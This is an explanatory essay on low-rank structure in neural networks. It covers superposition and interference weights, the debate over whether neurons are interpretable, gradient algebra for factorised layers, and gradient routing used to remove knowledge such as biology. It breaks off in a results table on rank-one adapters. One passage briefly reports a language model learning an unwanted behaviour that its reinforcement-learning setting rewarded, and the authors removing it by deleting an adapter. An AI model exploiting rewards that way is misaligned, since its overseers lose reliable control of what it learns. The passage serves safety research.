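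Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2018) developed this approach in *Linking Connectivity, Dynamics, and Computations in Low-Rank Recurrent Neural Networks*. They modelled connectivity as the sum of a random matrix and a low-rank one, and showed how to predict the network's main variables from the angles between the vectors m and n, the inputs and the direction that drives the output. They also used the theory to design networks for particular tasks. A rank-1 term was enough for a network to respond to one stimulus and ignore another, with n overlapping the first stimulus and m overlapping the output direction. They used rank 2 to make the response depend on context.

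A network's rank gives the number of variables but doesn't determine how they interact. Dubreuil, Valente and colleagues (2022), in *The role of population structure in computations through neural dynamics*, trained low-rank networks on several standard neuroscience tasks. They described each neuron by its entries in m, n and the input vectors, and fitted a statistical distribution to these entries. They then built new networks by drawing neurons from the distribution, and checked whether these could still do the task, to test whether the distribution had captured what mattered. A single Gaussian distribution was enough for a simple perceptual decision at rank 1, and for comparing two stimuli across a delay at rank 2. Rank 1 was also enough for context-dependent decisions, but the neurons had to form more than one subpopulation. A context signal pushed some of them towards the flat part of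 their nonlinearity, where they barely respond, so they stopped passing on the stimulus that was irrelevant in that context.

Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues (2021) showed in *Shaping Dynamics With Multiple Populations in Low-Rank Recurrent Networks* that a rank-R network with enough subpopulations can approximate any R-dimensional dynamical system. Some three-dimensional systems are chaotic, so even a rank-3 network can be very hard to predict over long periods.

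Researchers have since fitted low-rank networks to measured activity. In *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs*, Valente, Pillow and Ostojic (2022) first used them to work out how ordinary trained networks solved cognitive tasks, then applied them to recordings from monkeys making decisions. The fitted models also predict the effects of silencing particular neurons. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to noisy dynamics. Its models needed fewer variables than competing methods on several datasets.

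Such models can miss dynamics in the original circuit. A rank-one network without a changing input cannot oscillate, because the rate of change of c depends only on c, so c can never pass the same value in both directions. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic found that a strong random component of the connectivity can also generate chaotic fluctuations across the whole population, and a model with only a few variables would leave most of these out. A model can also fit the data well and still have the wrong dynamics. In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) fitted models to only a subset of the neurons in simulated circuits, some of them low-rank. The fitted models could contain stable states that the original circuit lacked, so an experimenter who fully understood such a model would still be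 wrong about the circuit.

### Three features in two dimensions

These tasks involve only a few variables, while a language model has to keep track of a great many words, topics and grammatical roles. The toy model of superposition that Elhage and colleagues trained shows what happens when the variables outnumber the dimensions. A matrix W compresses the features, Wᵀ expands them again, and a ReLU follows. A small case has three features and two dimensions, with the features' directions 120 degrees apart:

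```
     | 1  -0.5   -0.5  |           |  1    -0.5  -0.5 |
W =  | 0   0.87  -0.87 |    WᵀW =  | -0.5   1    -0.5 |
                                   | -0.5  -0.5   1   |
```

The columns of W are the three directions, and the entries of WᵀW are the virtual weights between features. Ideally, the network would return its input unchanged, which would require WᵀW to have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. No rank-2 matrix has that form for three features, and here the off-diagonal entries are −0.5 instead of zero.

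| Input | After WᵀW | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 0.4, 0) | (0.8, −0.1, −0.7) | (0.8, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When only one feature is active, it comes through intact because the ReLU removes the interference. Two equally active features each come through at half strength, and three cancel out. When a strong and a weak feature are active together, the weak one can disappear.

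Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If each is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active in only about 1% of the cases where at least one is. If each is active half the time, the figure is 57%. Superposition therefore causes few errors when features are sparse, but it still makes the weights harder to interpret. Suppose the features are French, questions and computer code. The −0.5s seem to show that the network treats French as evidence against code, although the task contains no such rule. French does weaken the code signal when both are present, so a reader who took the weights literally would correctly predict the network's errors but misunderstand what it had learned to do.

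The SVD of WᵀW doesn't separate the three features, because it has only two components with nonzero singular values. Both values are 1.5, so even the directions of those components are arbitrary within the plane they span.

### The least possible overlap

A cleverer arrangement can't avoid the problem, because there is a minimum amount of overlap for any number of directions. Take N directions of length 1 in d dimensions, where N is greater than d, and measure the overlap of each pair by its dot product. The table of all the dot products, G = WᵀW, has N ones on its diagonal and rank at most d. Its eigenvalues (the amounts by which it stretches its own principal directions) add up to N, and at most d of them are nonzero. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, at N/d each, so it is at least N²/d. That sum also equals the sum of the squares of all the entries of G. Subtracting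 the N ones on the diagonal and dividing by the N(N − 1) other entries gives the smallest possible average squared overlap:

(N²/d − N) / (N(N − 1)) = (N − d) / (d(N − 1)).

By the Welch bound, at least one pair must overlap by at least the square root of this, ignoring the sign. The bound is 0.5 for three directions in a plane, so the 120-degree arrangement is as good as possible. For 100 directions in 20 dimensions, it is 0.20.

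The bound rises slowly as features are added. In 20 dimensions it never exceeds 1/√20, or about 0.22, however many features there are. But overlaps accumulate when several features are active, and each additional feature adds a row and column of virtual weights to interpret. The bound also assumes that the network keeps all N features at full length, though it can drop some instead.

### Interference weights

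Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, used the same toy model to study the connections rather than the features. Their main example had 100 features, each active 2% of the time, in 20 dimensions, and they stopped training early because that better matched patterns in real language models. They then removed each virtual weight in turn and recorded the change in the loss. They counted a weight as part of what the network learned to do if removing it made the loss worse, and as interference otherwise. A second definition compares each virtual weight with the one the network would ideally have. The two definitions can disagree, since a weight may be larger than ideal and still help.

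Training a second network from a different random start was another way to distinguish useful weights from interference weights. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. After full training, the useful weights agreed perfectly between the networks, but the interference weights still did not.

In this simple model, size alone nearly separates the useful weights from the interference, so a reader could ignore small weights. The researchers therefore built a harder version with 128 features in 16 dimensions, in which the network had to imitate a random pattern of connections between features instead of copying the features. In that version, useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size. Removing each weight in turn would still separate them, but this is impractical for large models because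 the number of virtual weights grows with the square of the number of features, and ten million features would have 100 trillion pairs.

Olah and colleagues also doubt that a compressed network's weights are the sum of a separate contribution from each circuit. For example, two features can lie at opposite ends of one axis. If both need doubling, a single weight of 2 doubles both, whereas adding a separate contribution for each would give 4. They offered the note with low confidence, as something like a preliminary talk at a lab meeting, and were not fully convinced that safety researchers can ignore interference weights.

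In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson then looked for such weights in a one-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a 256-dimensional residual stream. They analysed the model in terms of tokens, their positions in the text, and 4,096 features from a transcoder, a second network that imitates an MLP using features that are mostly inactive. Multiplying out the matrices between these units turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. The direct connections from tokens to output tokens account for 16.8 million of these, but the model stores them as two thin matrices with 2.1 million entries in total. These connections form a factorised layer of rank 256, so they cannot all vary independently.

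They scored the virtual weights in two ways. Effectiveness is an estimate of how much removing a weight would change the model's predictions, and helpfulness is how much removing it would worsen the loss. Harmful weights appeared across the whole range of sizes. The misleading connection from "IN" to "utions" is only about a thousandth as effective as the most effective connections from "IN", because other paths through the model almost always outweigh it. Ranking the connections from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size put sensible upper-case continuations, such as "T" and "E", at the top.

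Large weights were helpful for some features and misleading for others. A feature for Chinese text had its largest connections to pieces of Chinese characters and to the Chinese full stop, which were helpful. But for a feature that responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, the largest connections led to Arabic script. A third feature responds to line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive inputs came from positions in the text. Other inputs, which arrive through attention, nearly cancelled these, so reading either set alone would give a false explanation.

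Most of the virtual weights have very little effect. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, equivalent to a 1% fall in the probability the model typically gives the correct next token. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.07 nats. Keeping only 1%, roughly as many weights as the original model has parameters, badly damaged performance. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. The researchers estimate that the strongest 2.43% of all the weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is still about 8 million weights. The strongest 13.6%, or about 45 million, account for 99%. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could have a different effect.

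Filtering makes individual connections easier to interpret, but it doesn't produce a short description of the model. Turner and colleagues suspect that this is partly because of the choice of units. A description in terms of parts of speech, for example, might need far fewer connections than one in terms of individual tokens, and some of the transcoder's features were polysemantic. The model's loss was also still falling when training stopped, so further training might have changed this result. Editing the model is also difficult, because each original parameter contributes to thousands of virtual weights, so no change to the parameters removes just one.

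### The case that neurons are already legible

Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, challenges the idea that superposition is what makes networks hard to read. It argues that researchers misread the original evidence for this idea and that most neurons are already interpretable. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped find some of that evidence.

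The best-known example is in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, where a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah took this to mean that the network was storing the car signal among the dog neurons for later layers to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no second published circuit of the same kind. Another neuron in the network responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata's explanation is that it detects a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post …* (2026), a news report on Cammarata's essay.

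Retraining gave stronger evidence. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. With the same model size and training data, architectural changes that help deep layers learn raised the share to 99 to 100%. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts rather than combining unrelated ones, so one car neuron replaced many neurons for particular kinds of car. From the toy model of superposition, we would have expected the smaller versions to mix more unrelated concepts.

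Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately in the language model Qwen3-32B and estimates that about 90% have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes much of the remaining mixture of jobs to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends its job to neighbouring cases during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself".

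These percentages depend on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges, and on how weak an activation can be and still count. For example, the "diy" neuron's history explains why it fires on both "iy" and "do it yourself", but a reader who knew only that it detects "iy" would not have predicted the second. An explanation found afterwards is less useful than a description that predicts the neuron's behaviour on new text.

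*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested such predictions on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. Using these descriptions, another model could distinguish passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Activations simulated from the descriptions reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from switching a neuron off, but only where the neuron was strongly active. The simulation is the more demanding test, because a model can distinguish text about Colorado from random text even with a vague description. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

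Other studies support a return to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a long list, and it became popular largely because neurons seemed unreadable. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" in seemingly unrelated contexts, including text about the Gospel writer and text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. However,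 making the model get a fact wrong usually meant changing many neurons, so readable neurons did not make facts easy to edit.

The same news report also summarises criticism of the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Those comments came before the paper by Tigges and colleagues, which at least partly addresses Potts's objection. Hilton's objection remains, because labelling every neuron is still far from explaining how the neurons together produce an answer. Cammarata concedes that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

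*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) replied more specifically, repeating the sparsity test on 23 models. Within each family of ordinary models, the share of neurons needed to keep the loss within 2.9% fell as models grew, but the number needed rose. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The original figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also left out an expert that is always switched on, and including it raises the share of active neurons kept under the same rule from 7.8% to about 18%. The rising counts show that explaining a single prediction neuron by neuron takes more work in larger models. They don't show that any given neuron is hard to interpret, and inneratom-ai has yet to test the 90% claim.

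The two sides are partly talking about different parts of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because compression is much more necessary in the stream and superposition everywhere would create too much noise. Linsefors also notes that the parameter decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues found fewer active MLP subcomponents than there are neurons. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, weakened one piece of evidence for the other side. They re-examined a toy model that appeared to compute 100 separate functions with 50 neurons and found that it relied on a noisy residual stream that mixed its inputs.

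If Linsefors is right, legible neurons and interference weights can coexist. In the model that Turner and colleagues studied, each token is a perfectly legible unit, but 4,096 tokens share 256 dimensions, which creates a spurious connection from "IN" to "utions". Neurons connected through a narrow residual stream have the same problem, however legible each one is. Cammarata's small image networks also don't establish what a low-rank layer would do. The linear bottleneck in a low-rank layer has no preferred axes, so a network could learn broad, sensible concepts and still spread each one across all r bottleneck numbers.

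## Where gradients go in a factorised network

Features that share a bottleneck can interfere with one another when a network runs. They can also interfere during training, because the gradient from every example updates the same two factors in a factorised layer. We can calculate how much training on one example changes the output for another with a little algebra.

### The gradients of the two factors

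In an ordinary layer y = Wx, let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to y. The gradient for W is then G = δxᵀ, a matrix whose (i, j) entry is δᵢxⱼ. A training step of size η changes W by −ηG.

In a factorised layer y = BAx, the matrix B takes the bottleneck Ax as its input, so its gradient is δ(Ax)ᵀ. The matrix A produces the bottleneck, and the loss changes with the bottleneck at the rate Bᵀδ, so the gradient for A is (Bᵀδ)xᵀ. In terms of G, these are GAᵀ and BᵀG. After one step the product becomes

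(B − ηGAᵀ)(A − ηBᵀG) = BA − η(GAᵀA + BBᵀG) + η²GAᵀBᵀG.

For small η the last term is negligible, so W changes by about −η(GAᵀA + BBᵀG).

The part GAᵀA, which comes from the change in B, can alter any output direction but depends only on the r input directions that A reads. The part BBᵀG, which comes from the change in A, can depend on any input direction but alters only the r output directions that B writes to. Each part has rank at most r, so low rank does concentrate the learning signal within each step. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix at rank 10, one step changes W in at most 20 independent directions, even if G, summed over thousands of examples, has full rank.

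The product W = BA doesn't determine how much each factor contributes to learning. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W, a small gradient step on B changes W in proportion to GAᵀA, and one on A changes W in proportion to BBᵀG. Doubling A and halving B leaves the layer's outputs unchanged, but makes the first term four times as large and the second a quarter of its size. A new LoRA adapter is an extreme case because its B starts at zero, so A receives no gradient on the first step and only B learns.

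### Two inputs and one bottleneck

Suppose a layer has one output, with B = 1 and A = (1, 1)/√2. The input (1, 0) stands for French text and (0, 1) for computer code. We train only on the French input, with δ = 1 and η = 0.1. To first order, the outputs change as follows.

| What the step updates | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A full matrix W | −0.10 | 0 |
| Factor B alone | −0.05 | −0.05 |
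| Factor A alone | −0.10 | 0 |

In the full matrix, the two inputs use different weights, so training on French doesn't change the output for code. In the factorised layer, both inputs produce the same bottleneck value, 1/√2, so B gives them the same output. Half of the total effect of B's update is therefore on the code input, even though the training step used only French. The update to A doesn't affect the code input, because it changes only the entry that multiplies the French input.

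The same calculation works for any pair of inputs. Training on x changes the output for another input x′ by

−η(x·x′)δ in a full matrix, and by

−η[(Ax·Ax′)δ + (x·x′)BBᵀδ] in a factorised layer.

For perpendicular inputs, x·x′ is zero and only the overlap of their bottleneck values, Ax·Ax′, remains. A bottleneck of rank r can hold at most r perpendicular directions, so if there are more than r inputs to keep apart, training on some will disturb others. With r or fewer, whether they interfere depends on A. If A were the 2 by 2 identity matrix, for example, French and code would not interfere.

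Confining updates to a subspace therefore does not separate tasks. All the examples share the same few directions, and a rank limit does not determine how those directions are divided among them. Sharing can be useful. If the two inputs were "Paris" and "Lyon" and the layer had to recognise French cities, the crossover would count as generalisation. But the rank limit does not help someone who wants to find French in one place and code in another.

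### Why factorised training favours low rank

Factorised training also tends to produce matrices of lower rank than the architecture allows. One reason, which Khodak and colleagues described, is that weight decay on the two factors penalises the sum of the singular values of their product. A rank-one piece of size σ is a column of length b times a row of length a, with ab = σ. Its weight decay penalty is a² + b², which is smallest when both lengths equal √σ, giving 2σ. Adding up the pieces of the SVD gives a total penalty of twice the sum of the singular values, and no other pair of factors for the same matrix has a smaller penalty.

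Weight decay on W itself penalises the sum of the squared singular values, whereas decay on the factors in effect penalises the sum of the singular values themselves. For a matrix with singular values 5 and 0 and another with 3 and 4, the squares add up to 25 in both cases, so ordinary weight decay penalises them equally. The unsquared sums are 5 and 7, so decay on the factors favours the first matrix, which has rank one. Decay on the factors also pulls a singular value towards zero with the same force however small the value gets, whereas the pull from a squared penalty fades. Small components that contribute little to the task therefore tend to disappear completely, even when the inner dimension is large enough to impose no rank limit.

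A preference for low rank is a preference for sharing. Suppose the training data require three of the four weights in a layer to be 1 and never test the other:

```
 | 1  ? |
 | 1  1 |
```

Light weight decay on W sets the untested weight to 0, while the same decay on the factors sets it to 1. The two rows are then identical, and the sum of the singular values is 2 instead of 2.24. Decay on the factors has extended a pattern from the tested weights to the untested one. That may be a good guess, but it makes the weights more dependent on each other.

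Gradient descent has a similar tendency without any weight decay, if the factors start small. For a single weight w = ba with a = b > 0 and gradient g, the formula above gives a change of −η(a² + b²)g = −2ηwg per step, so for a given gradient, a weight changes in proportion to its current size. Suppose a factorised layer learns a matrix with singular values 3 and 1 under a squared-error loss, with both components starting at 0.01. The larger component gets halfway at time 0.95 and the smaller at 2.30, where time is the number of steps multiplied by η. In an unfactorised layer, both get halfway at about 0.69. At time 1.5, the factorised layer has learned 96% of the larger component and 17% of the smaller one, so stopping there gives a matrix close to rank one.

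This last account has been proved for linear networks when the inputs spread evenly in all directions and the factors start small, with matching sizes and in line with the target's singular directions. Each singular value then grows independently of the others. The weight decay result and the update formula hold for a factorised layer inside any network, including a nonlinear one, because there is no nonlinearity between B and A. However, in a nonlinear network G depends on every other layer and changes as those layers train, so the singular values no longer grow independently, and there is no comparable general guarantee that the final rank will be low.

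The evidence for nonlinear networks is mostly observational and mixed. Balzano and colleagues stress how often low rank emerges in them, but some of Xu's transformers failed when cut to rank 64, even though they had followed a simple path through training. These derivations also assume plain gradient descent, while language models usually train with Adam, which rescales each parameter's gradient.

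### Assigning updates by masking gradients

Since the shape of the weights doesn't sort examples into separate places, a developer who wants separation has to impose it. Gradient routing does this with labels on the training data. Cloud and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2024, multiply the gradient at chosen points in the network by a mask that depends on the example. The mask m is usually 0 or 1. Where an activation a would normally pass to the next layer, the network passes on

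m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a),

where stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient through. The result equals a whatever the mask, so the network's output stays the same. When m is 0, the weights that produced a learn nothing through that activation.

This scheme restricts updates to A but not to B. Masking the bottleneck changes A's gradient to (m∘Bᵀδ)xᵀ, where ∘ multiplies entry by entry, so only the chosen rows of A learn. B's gradient is still δ(Ax)ᵀ, so every column of B still learns from every example. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same thing happens in a transformer's MLP. Its version computes all the gradients as usual, then sets to zero those of any parameters that the example should not change. This prevents the unwanted updates and avoids distorting the gradients of earlier layers.

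In an experiment with handwritten digits, masking gradients separated information that a bottleneck alone left mixed. Cloud and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a few numbers and then reconstructs it. Theirs used 32 numbers for each 28 by 28 pixel image. An autoencoder trained only on the digits 0 to 4 could also support good reconstructions of 5 to 9, and vice versa, so the two groups naturally share an encoding. The researchers then trained on all ten digits, sending the gradients from 0 to 4 to one half of the 32 numbers and those from 5 to 9 to the other half, and penalised large encodings. A separate decoder trained on the second half alone could reconstruct 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced almost the same image every time.

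The case for routing depends on labels being incomplete, because a developer who could label all the unwanted data could more simply delete it before training. Unmasked words such as "Oregon" joined "California" at the chosen coordinate, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. They suggest that training on labelled examples builds features in the chosen region, and that related unlabelled examples then use those features. This lowers the error on the unlabelled examples, so δ shrinks and little gradient remains to build the same features elsewhere. They tested the idea by trying to remove knowledge of stories about forests and trees from a 28-million-parameter model of children's stories. When only some of those stories had labels, routing worked better than filtering out the labelled ones.

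### Removing Spanish and biology

Shilov and colleagues ran a more thorough comparison with filtering. In each transformer block, they reserved 64 MLP neurons and one of the 32 attention heads for the knowledge they wanted to remove. Text confidently labelled for removal updated only these reserved parameters. For some of the other text, they set the reserved parameters to zero while the model made its predictions, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. The remaining text updated all parameters as usual. After training, they permanently set the reserved parameters to zero.

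Their larger model had 254 million parameters and trained on English Wikipedia. The target was biology, whose articles made up 3.7% of the text. For comparison, a weak filter dropped the articles labelled as biology, and a strict filter also dropped medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The results are easiest to read as compute penalties, where a penalty of 38% means that an ordinary model could reach the same loss with 38% less training compute.

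| Method | Biology | Related sciences | Other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |
| Gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Masking removed slightly more biology knowledge than either filter. It damaged knowledge of related sciences less than the strict filter did, but a good deal more than the weak one. It also did worse than both filters on other topics, where the filtered models improved because they used the freed compute to train on more of that text. Whether masking is worth choosing over the weak filter depends on how dangerous the last few percent of the biology knowledge would be.

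Shilov and colleagues measured leakage from unlabelled text in a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model whose training data included 965,000 Spanish tokens, so roughly 0.7% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the network. A filter that missed the same text would leak all of it. In the largest model, which had 64 million parameters, leakage stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled, but smaller models leaked more.

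The researchers also looked for absorption directly, by recording the size of each update with the masks switched off. Relative to the size of the weights, Spanish text produced much larger updates than English text in the reserved parameters, but updates of similar size in the other parameters. Gradient size therefore can't fully explain why so little Spanish leaked, and the researchers suspect that gradient direction matters too.

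Deleted knowledge might still be easy to recover, so the researchers fine-tuned each Wikipedia model on a mixture of biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of an unfiltered model. This took only 50 steps after a standard unlearning method, which corrupts a finished model's internal representations of the target. It took 325 steps with the weak filter and 350 with either the strict filter or gradient masking. The masked model was slightly worse in general, which could have slowed its relearning. Compared with less-trained filtered models of equal general ability, it took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered model. Its biology loss fell faster at first, so some of the knowledge was easier to recover.

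These results are good evidence for removal, but weaker evidence for localisation. The masked Wikipedia model already had an 85% compute penalty on biology before deletion. Most of the effect came from preventing the model from learning biology, since one head and 64 neurons per block had to absorb nearly all of it. Shilov and colleagues also tried a looser version, with 256 reserved neurons per block and no masks on the embeddings or the MLPs' output matrices. Its penalty on biology was 30% before deletion and 88% afterwards. That model had learned a fair amount of biology, and most of that knowledge depended on the reserved parameters.

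### Larger models and several modules

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the method to several kinds of knowledge at once. They added four small modules to every MLP, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Their main model had 800 million parameters and was trained on about 40 million tokens from each domain and 16 billion tokens of general text. On text from a domain, only that domain's module was active alongside the shared weights. Training on that text always updated the module, and updated the shared weights about half the time. A developer can then switch on different modules for different users.

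Each model's score compares it with an ordinary model trained on everything. A score of 1 means the two perform equally, and 0.5 means the model performs as well as the ordinary one did halfway through training. Switching a module off gave scores close to those of a model trained from scratch without that domain, so one training run gave similar results to five separate runs. The pattern held from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the gap between kept and removed knowledge widened with size. That gap is relative, though, and Roland and colleagues note in a summary of the work that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms.

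With half the labels missing, the routed model scored 0.60 on removed domains and 0.96 on general text, while a filtered model scored 0.85 and 0.99. This agrees with Shilov and colleagues' result at a larger scale. But in both studies, the labels were missing at random. A real classifier is more likely to miss a particular kind of text, such as virology written in an unusual style, and the model may not absorb that text as easily.

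*Learn to be Unlearned* (2026) describes a method that tries to avoid hand-made labels. It clusters the training data by meaning and divides the parameters into blocks, and a small learned router chooses which block gets the main update from each cluster. To remove an example later, the developer applies an existing unlearning method to one block only. On two standard tests, this damaged the rest of the model less than existing methods did, with a similar degree of forgetting.

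### Routing or shape?

All these networks have both masks and special modules, so the localisation could come from either. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They added two adapters to a language model, trained it in a setting that rewarded an unwanted behaviour, and then deleted one adapter. With routing, the deletion reduced the behaviour to nearly zero. Without routing, the same deletion left the behaviour in about 22% of attempts, so having a separate adapter was not enough to localise it.

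Roland and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories, with a module for each of four story topics. They kept the modules the same and varied only the amount of masking, which changed the share of topic batches that updated the shared weights. The last column gives the model's score on removed topics after an attacker fine-tunes it on a little text from those topics.

| Model | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed, then fine-tuned |
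|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights never learn from topic batches | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Shared weights always learn from them | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

Without masking, the shared weights learned much of each topic, and a little fine-tuning restored almost all of it. But the gap between kept and removed topics was about as large without masking (0.15) as with it (0.19). Each module was still active only for its own topic and occasionally for general text, so choosing which module runs on which data localises some of the learning even without masking. This choice is also a form of assignment, and it is unrelated to rank.

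In the experiment most relevant to low rank, Roland and colleagues replaced the small MLP modules in 100-million-parameter models with LoRA adapters that had the same number of parameters. They trained both types of module with gradient routing from the start, and also with the more usual method of fine-tuning each module on top of a finished model that had not been trained on the sensitive domains. Results differed between the two training methods, but within each method the low-rank adapters localised knowledge about as well as the nonlinear MLPs.

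LoRA adapters trained in the usual way matched filtering in the main experiment, but this may not be because of their low rank. With every other weight frozen, all the gradient goes to the adapter, which Shilov and colleagues point out closely resembles their masking. When half the labels were missing, the base model had already learned from the unlabelled text, and removing the adapters left a score of 0.85, no better than filtering. Switching on all four adapters at once also lowered performance in every domain, whereas the routed modules worked together without loss. Roland and colleagues have no clear explanation for that difference.

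The size of a module matters more than its rank. Shilov and colleagues' smallest reserve was too small to learn much biology. Roland and colleagues found that modules could also be too large when labels were missing, and had to shrink each one from 10% of the MLP's width to 1.25% to get good results. A developer therefore has to choose a size that suits the amount of knowledge and the quality of the labels, but neither study gives a rule for choosing it.

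### Localised but not readable

Routing identifies which data trained a set of parameters, but not what those parameters compute. For example, in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia so that each of the roughly six million articles could be removed separately. Every MLP had 500 always-active shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 others. Each article activated 100 neurons from the pool, which a random number generator picked using the article's title.

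This design has no gradient mask. An inactive neuron gets no gradient, and the difference between shared and specific knowledge emerges from training. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this difference to interference. When a fact appears in only one article, the shared neurons receive a learning signal for it, but also updates from every other article. The article's own neurons receive the same signal with far fewer competing updates, so they fit the fact first. The error then falls, leaving little for the shared neurons to learn. The shared neurons do store facts that appear in many articles, because training reinforces those facts repeatedly.

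To test this, the researchers switched off an article's neurons and switched on those of the most similar article. The model lost most of the facts that only the first article contained and kept those that several articles shared, much like a model retrained without the first article. Two unlearning methods based on further training damaged both kinds of fact at similar rates.

The knowledge is well localised here, in the sense that a known set of 100 neurons per layer carries what is unique to an article. Two articles have only 1.25 neurons in common on average, so removing one article barely affects the other. However, no single neuron is readable on its own. Because 100 of the 8,000 neurons are active at a time and they are chosen at random, each one takes part in about 75,000 unrelated articles, which makes it thoroughly polysemantic.

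## Reading low-rank fine-tuning updates

If fine-tuning freezes a model's original weights, everything the model learns goes into its adapters, which are small enough that a reader could hope to examine them in full. Rank-one adapters are the most promising case because we can change only the scale and sign of their factors without changing the model, whereas in a higher-rank adapter we can also mix the bottleneck activations.

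### One number and one vector

A rank-one adapter consists of a row a and a column b. It changes a layer's output from W₀x to

W₀x + (a·x)b.

The adapter therefore measures one number, a·x, and adds that multiple of a fixed vector, b. The row works as a detector and the column as a steering direction, which is a vector that pushes the model's activations towards some behaviour. With a = (1, −1) and b = (2, 1), for example, three inputs have these effects:

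| Input x | Number measured | Vector added |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2 | (4, 2) |
| (2, 2) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (1, 3) | −2 | (−4, −2) |

The adapter has no effect on the second input and opposite effects on the other two. The number has no threshold, so high values can correspond to one feature and low values to an unrelated one. TopKLoRA adds a threshold.

To find out what an adapter detects, researchers run the model on a lot of text and look at where a·x is largest. The effect of b depends on which matrix the adapter changes. Two matrices in each transformer layer write to the residual stream, the attention output matrix and the MLP output matrix. In an adapter on either of these, b is a direction in the stream, so researchers can turn it into a list of tokens or add it to another model's activations. The other matrices read from the stream. In an adapter on one of those, b changes the inputs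 to the MLP's neurons or the attention heads' queries, keys or values, and its effect on the stream depends on what the MLP or the heads do next.

### Reasoning in 448 numbers

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, used such adapters to study what fine-tuning changes in a model. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on 1,000 worked solutions by DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. They put rank-one adapters on three MLP matrices and four attention matrices in each of the 64 layers. Each adapter produces one number per token, so the whole change to the model passes through 448 numbers at each token. The adapters have less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model, but they produced most of the improvement seen with full fine-tuning.

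| Benchmark | Original model | Rank-one adapters | Full fine-tuning | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
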